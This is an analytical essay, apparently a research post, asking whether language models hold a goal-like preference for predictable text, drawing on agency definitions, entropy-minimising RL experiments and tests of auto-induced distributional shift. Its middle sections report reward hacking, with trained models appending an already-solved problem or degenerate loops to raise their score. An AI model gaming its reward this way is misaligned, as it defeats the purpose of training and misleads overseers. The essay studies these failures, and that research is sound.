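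Under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning on the heater even if somebody had converted the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent either, because it is frozen once training ends, but that the training process that produced it is.

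To apply this to the crater loop, suppose engineers trained the network on text in which third copies of a sentence were exactly as common as before but always led to gibberish. The training would be necessary because a frozen network couldn't learn about the change. An accurate predictor would still give the third copy the same probability, and so would a network that copied out of habit. A network that favoured predictable text would lower it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

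Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) prove a related condition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences how well the agent does. Pretraining lacks the first link, because the later text affects the model's score but isn't affected by its predictions. When the finished model writes, its predictions do affect the later text, but nothing scores the result. Only reinforcement learning has both links. The condition limits what pretraining can train a network to aim at, although the network could still have picked up some other aim by accident.

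### Is the agent the network or the whole system?

Perhaps the network is the wrong thing to examine on its own. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning that has two learned parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action and is trained only for accuracy. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to get reward, when the two parts together plainly are.

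Pretraining scores a language model only on how accurately it predicts text, and a greedy decoder always picks the token the model rates most likely. The two together might therefore pursue predictable text even if neither does so alone.

With beam search, the choice of an early word depends on what the word leads to. In the example from Hugging Face, beam search chose "The dog has" over "The nice woman" because "has" followed "dog" with a probability of 0.9. If that probability fell to 0.3, the probability of "The dog has" would drop from 0.36 to 0.12, below the 0.20 for "The nice woman", and beam search would switch. In both cases, greedy decoding picks "nice" and plain sampling picks "dog" 40% of the time, as long as the probabilities for the word after "The" stay the same.

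A network with beam search therefore meets the definition of an agent that seeks probable text. But it does so only because of a search that engineers wrote and can switch off, whereas the worrying possibility was a preference in the weights. Kenton and colleagues add that whether something counts as an agent depends on which parts of the world the description includes, so the network with its search can be an agent even if the network alone is not. For someone running a model with a decoder that looks ahead, the whole system matters, and it may steer the text toward a goal although the network does not.

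### Models rewarded for predictability

The strongest case for a goal in the weights comes from models trained with reinforcement learning. After that training, a model's token probabilities are a policy as well as an estimate of what comes next in human text. A policy is a rule for acting, and because training has shaped this one by its results, it can include preferences.

Some researchers have trained in almost exactly the preference at issue, hoping to improve reasoning without needing correct answers to learn from. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy on its own text:

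reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + ... + H_T) / T

Here H₁ is the entropy of the first next-token distribution in the response, H₂ is that of the second, and T is the number of tokens. This average is easy to exploit. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 1 bit, adding 900 tokens of a loop with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.1 bits. Another reward is the product of all the tokens' probabilities, which favours short answers because every extra token lowers the product.

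He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several of these rewards and saw both failures. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, while rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. Performance typically rose at first and then fell. In one run described in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy on programming problems peaked at 15.8% after 20 steps and finished at 8.3%. By then the model was writing about 8,174 tokens of degenerate text per answer. Their entropy was around 0.007 per token, which corresponds to an average token probability above 99%. With the same kind of reward, runs that varied the temperature collapsed to short responses instead.

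*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for low entropy came to write the same character whatever the prompt. The paper's main experiments used a related reward, which is higher the further each next-token distribution is from uniform. When a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model began, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. The extra text raised its score, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the trained one.

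The solved problem is the most instructive of these cases because it is easy to predict but isn't a loop. A model under pressure to be predictable reached the same result another way, as we would expect from Dennett's account. The collapsed models also wrote their degenerate answers while training sampled from them at random. A strong preference in the weights evidently survives sampling, so the near-absence of loops in GPT-2's text under plain sampling is stronger evidence that it had no such preference for them.

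Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such reward, but it also makes models more confident. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token in a response fell steadily during training. When the researchers split the training data by reward and trained on each part separately, entropy ended much lower with the high-reward part than with the low-reward part. This suggests that training raises the probability of responses that score well, whether or not they lead to easily predicted text. The result doesn't rule out a preference for such text, since predictable responses may also score better on average.

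The temperature at which a model loops is still a clue to whether looping was a goal. If training samples at a temperature of 1, it shapes the model's policy at that temperature. Loops that occur only at lower temperatures come from a different policy, which training never scored. Loops at a temperature of 1 would be more reason to suspect a goal, although a hard task can cause those too.

### An experiment on steering

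Murphy and Megan Kinniment tested tuned models for a different preference in *Steering Behaviour*. They asked each model to choose at random between two labelled answers. In a typical prompt, answer A was a string of abuse and conspiracy theories and answer B was a polite offer of help. The model only had to give the label, which is harmless in itself. A model that followed the instruction would give "A" and "B" equal probability. They used 1,088 such prompts, with the answers in varying order, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were toxic or both were harmless.

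Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, clearly favoured the label of the harmless answer. Curie, the fourth, did not. The four GPT-3 models without this tuning had almost no preference either way, and the same was true of the tuned models on the control prompts. The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of prompts, because Murphy and Kinniment made the prompts by combining about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates. They advise readers to imagine wider error bars.

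At first they took the result as a sign that the models looked ahead. They reasoned that "A" is a neutral token, so a model would avoid it only if it anticipated the toxic text that would follow. They later withdrew this reading because the toxic answer was already in the prompt, right beside its label. A model could have learned to avoid any token that appears near toxic text, without considering what comes next.

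A commenter pointed out another difficulty. If a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, a model that simply predicts well will also avoid "A". So a model that avoids an answer may just be accurately predicting a character who would avoid it.

Murphy and Kinniment had also thought the InstructGPT models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI then clarified that it had tuned most of them on human demonstrations and on model responses that raters had given the top score. This tuning is still next-token prediction, although selecting whole responses can favour early words that tend to lead to good endings, much as reinforcement learning does.

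They planned a follow-up to separate the explanations. Some prompts would require only a label, while others would lead the model to repeat the whole answer, for example by having it announce the result of a coin toss and the sentence that goes with it. If a model avoided the toxic option more strongly when it would have to write the toxic words, that would count as evidence of looking ahead. The experiment was still in progress when they published the post.

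The near-zero result for base GPT-3 is not evidence about predictability, because next-token prediction doesn't specifically train a model to avoid toxic text. Murphy and Kinniment suggested the rare-token test for base models, in which an odd string follows "this" once in 10,000 cases and leads to an endless run of the letter "a". They would count a model as failing if it produced the odd string.

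This criterion would catch only a strong preference. With b = 0.01 in the preference formula and 300 bits of surprisal saved, the string's probability rises by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, from 0.01% to 0.2%. The model would still write an ordinary word nearly every time, so it would pass. A researcher could detect the preference from the model's probabilities if they compared them with the right figure. The post puts the accurate probability at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, which would make a twentyfold excess look twofold.

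The run of a's causes a further problem because it is both predictable and repetitive. A model that chose it might like either property.

### Tests of the training method

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests of whether a training method produces systems that change what they are predicting to make it easier to predict. In one test, a learner makes two guesses per round, and the best guess for both is 0. But if its second guess is above 0.5, the first target stops varying in the next round. If that target normally has a variance of 1, guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces the expected squared error by 1 in the next round. A preference for predictable text would likewise lead a model to accept more error now in exchange for less later.

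With ordinary training, the learners passed the test by not taking the bargain. They often failed with population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. A learner whose earlier guesses had made its current targets easy looked strong, so the method copied it.

A second test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Yet Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though there was no population to select from.

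The cause was a misleading correlation. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the rewards that have followed it. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its record was mostly cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good, although switching to defection would have gained half a point every time. The learner behaved as if it were giving up reward now to get more later, even though its method gave future rewards no weight. Behaviour that seems to look ahead, as a loop might, can therefore have a much simpler cause.

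Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented these failures by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, another benefited. That fix didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made the system more accurate but also shifted users' interests further.

These tests evaluate training methods and are awkward to apply to a finished language model. The model would have to learn the rewards from a prompt or from further training. With a prompt, it might merely imitate a character who plans ahead, and further training would change the network being tested. The result is reassuring for pretraining on fixed text, because ordinary training passed even when the bargain was available. It is less reassuring for a company that trains several versions of a model, lets them write, and develops the ones whose text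 scores best, because that selection step is much like the one that failed.

### A proposed test with a poem

One experiment that nobody seems to have run would let a looping model switch to text that is just as predictable but doesn't repeat, such as a poem it has memorised.

The logic comes from Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good, provided it also guaranteed that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues apply this definition to an agent that other researchers had trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been going there to get the coin.

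If a model repeats a sentence because the result is predictable, it should be just as likely to produce an equally predictable poem, whereas the poem should make no difference if the model is copying.

Suppose a text has repeated a sentence several times, and the accurate probabilities are 0.90 for another copy, 0.05 for the first word of the poem, and 0.05 for the first word of ordinary prose. Over the next 50 tokens, the copy and the poem carry almost no surprisal, while the prose carries 150 bits. The table compares an accurate network with one that has a weak preference for predictable text (b = 0.02) and one that gives copying three times the correct weight.

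| Network | Another copy | Poem | Prose | Copy : poem | Poem : prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 18 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Prefers predictable text | 0.945 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 18 : 1 | 20 : 1 |
| Copies too much | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 54 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Both faulty networks repeat the sentence more than they should, so counting loops would not distinguish them, but the last two columns do. The preference moves probability from the prose to the loop and the poem in proportion to what each already had, so the ratio of loop to poem stays at 18 to 1. Excessive copying favours the loop over the prose and the poem equally.

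In a real model nobody knows the accurate probabilities, so the researchers would have to change only how predictable the poem is. They could train one copy of the network to recite a new poem, without training it to predict the opening words. A second copy would see the same opening equally often, but followed by different text each time. Both copies would be equally familiar with the opening, but only the first could predict what comes next. If the first copy gave the opening a higher probability in the middle of a loop than the second did, the likely reason would be the predictable text that follows. The poem should have no refrain, and its first word should not appear earlier in the passage, because copying would raise the probability of a repeated word.

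Mentioning the poem in the prompt would be simpler, but Ward and colleagues' work with GPT-4 shows how this could mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already knew. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. Mentioning the poem might likewise make the model predict that somebody wanted to read it.

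A new poem would also help to distinguish a goal from a set of habits. A network might favour certain stock phrases only because it has learned that they lead to predictable text. That network would not favour a newly learned poem, whereas one with a general preference for predictability should. If a network did not favour the poem, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might have the general preference but fail to infer that the poem would be predictable.

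### How much evidence is a successful fix?

An observation favours one explanation over another when it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, measures how strongly it does so. The numbers below are invented, but they show why the choice of decoder matters so much to the argument.

| Observation | Probability if the network has no preference | If it has a weak one | If it has a strong one |
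|---|---|---|---|
| A repetition penalty stops the loops | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Plain samples are no more predictable than human text | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

A penalty acts on copies whatever their cause, so it would probably stop the loops even in a network with a strong preference for repetition. If the chance of stopping them is 0.9 without such a preference and 0.7 with one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. Someone who gave a strong preference a 10% chance should then lower it only to 8% after seeing the penalty work. Plain sampling would reveal a strong preference almost every time because the loops would continue, as they did in the models rewarded for low entropy. If the chance that loops stop under plain sampling is 0.8 without a strong preference and 0.02 with one, the ratio is 40, and seeing them stop should lower the same person's estimate from 10% to about 0.3%.

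More fixes of the same kind add little evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would give a combined ratio of more than 12, but ten decoders that all discourage copying are not independent. If one of them works on a network that prefers predictable text, the others probably will too.

Even plain sampling provides little evidence about a weak preference, because accumulating errors could hide a small effect. The ratio is only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.3 again, so a 10% belief in a weak preference should fall to about 8%.

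The second observation is often false for tuned models. Either a preference or a narrow style could make their samples this predictable. If the probability of such samples were 0.9 with a preference and 0.7 without one, they would favour a preference by 1.3 to 1. A working penalty counts against a preference by about the same ratio.
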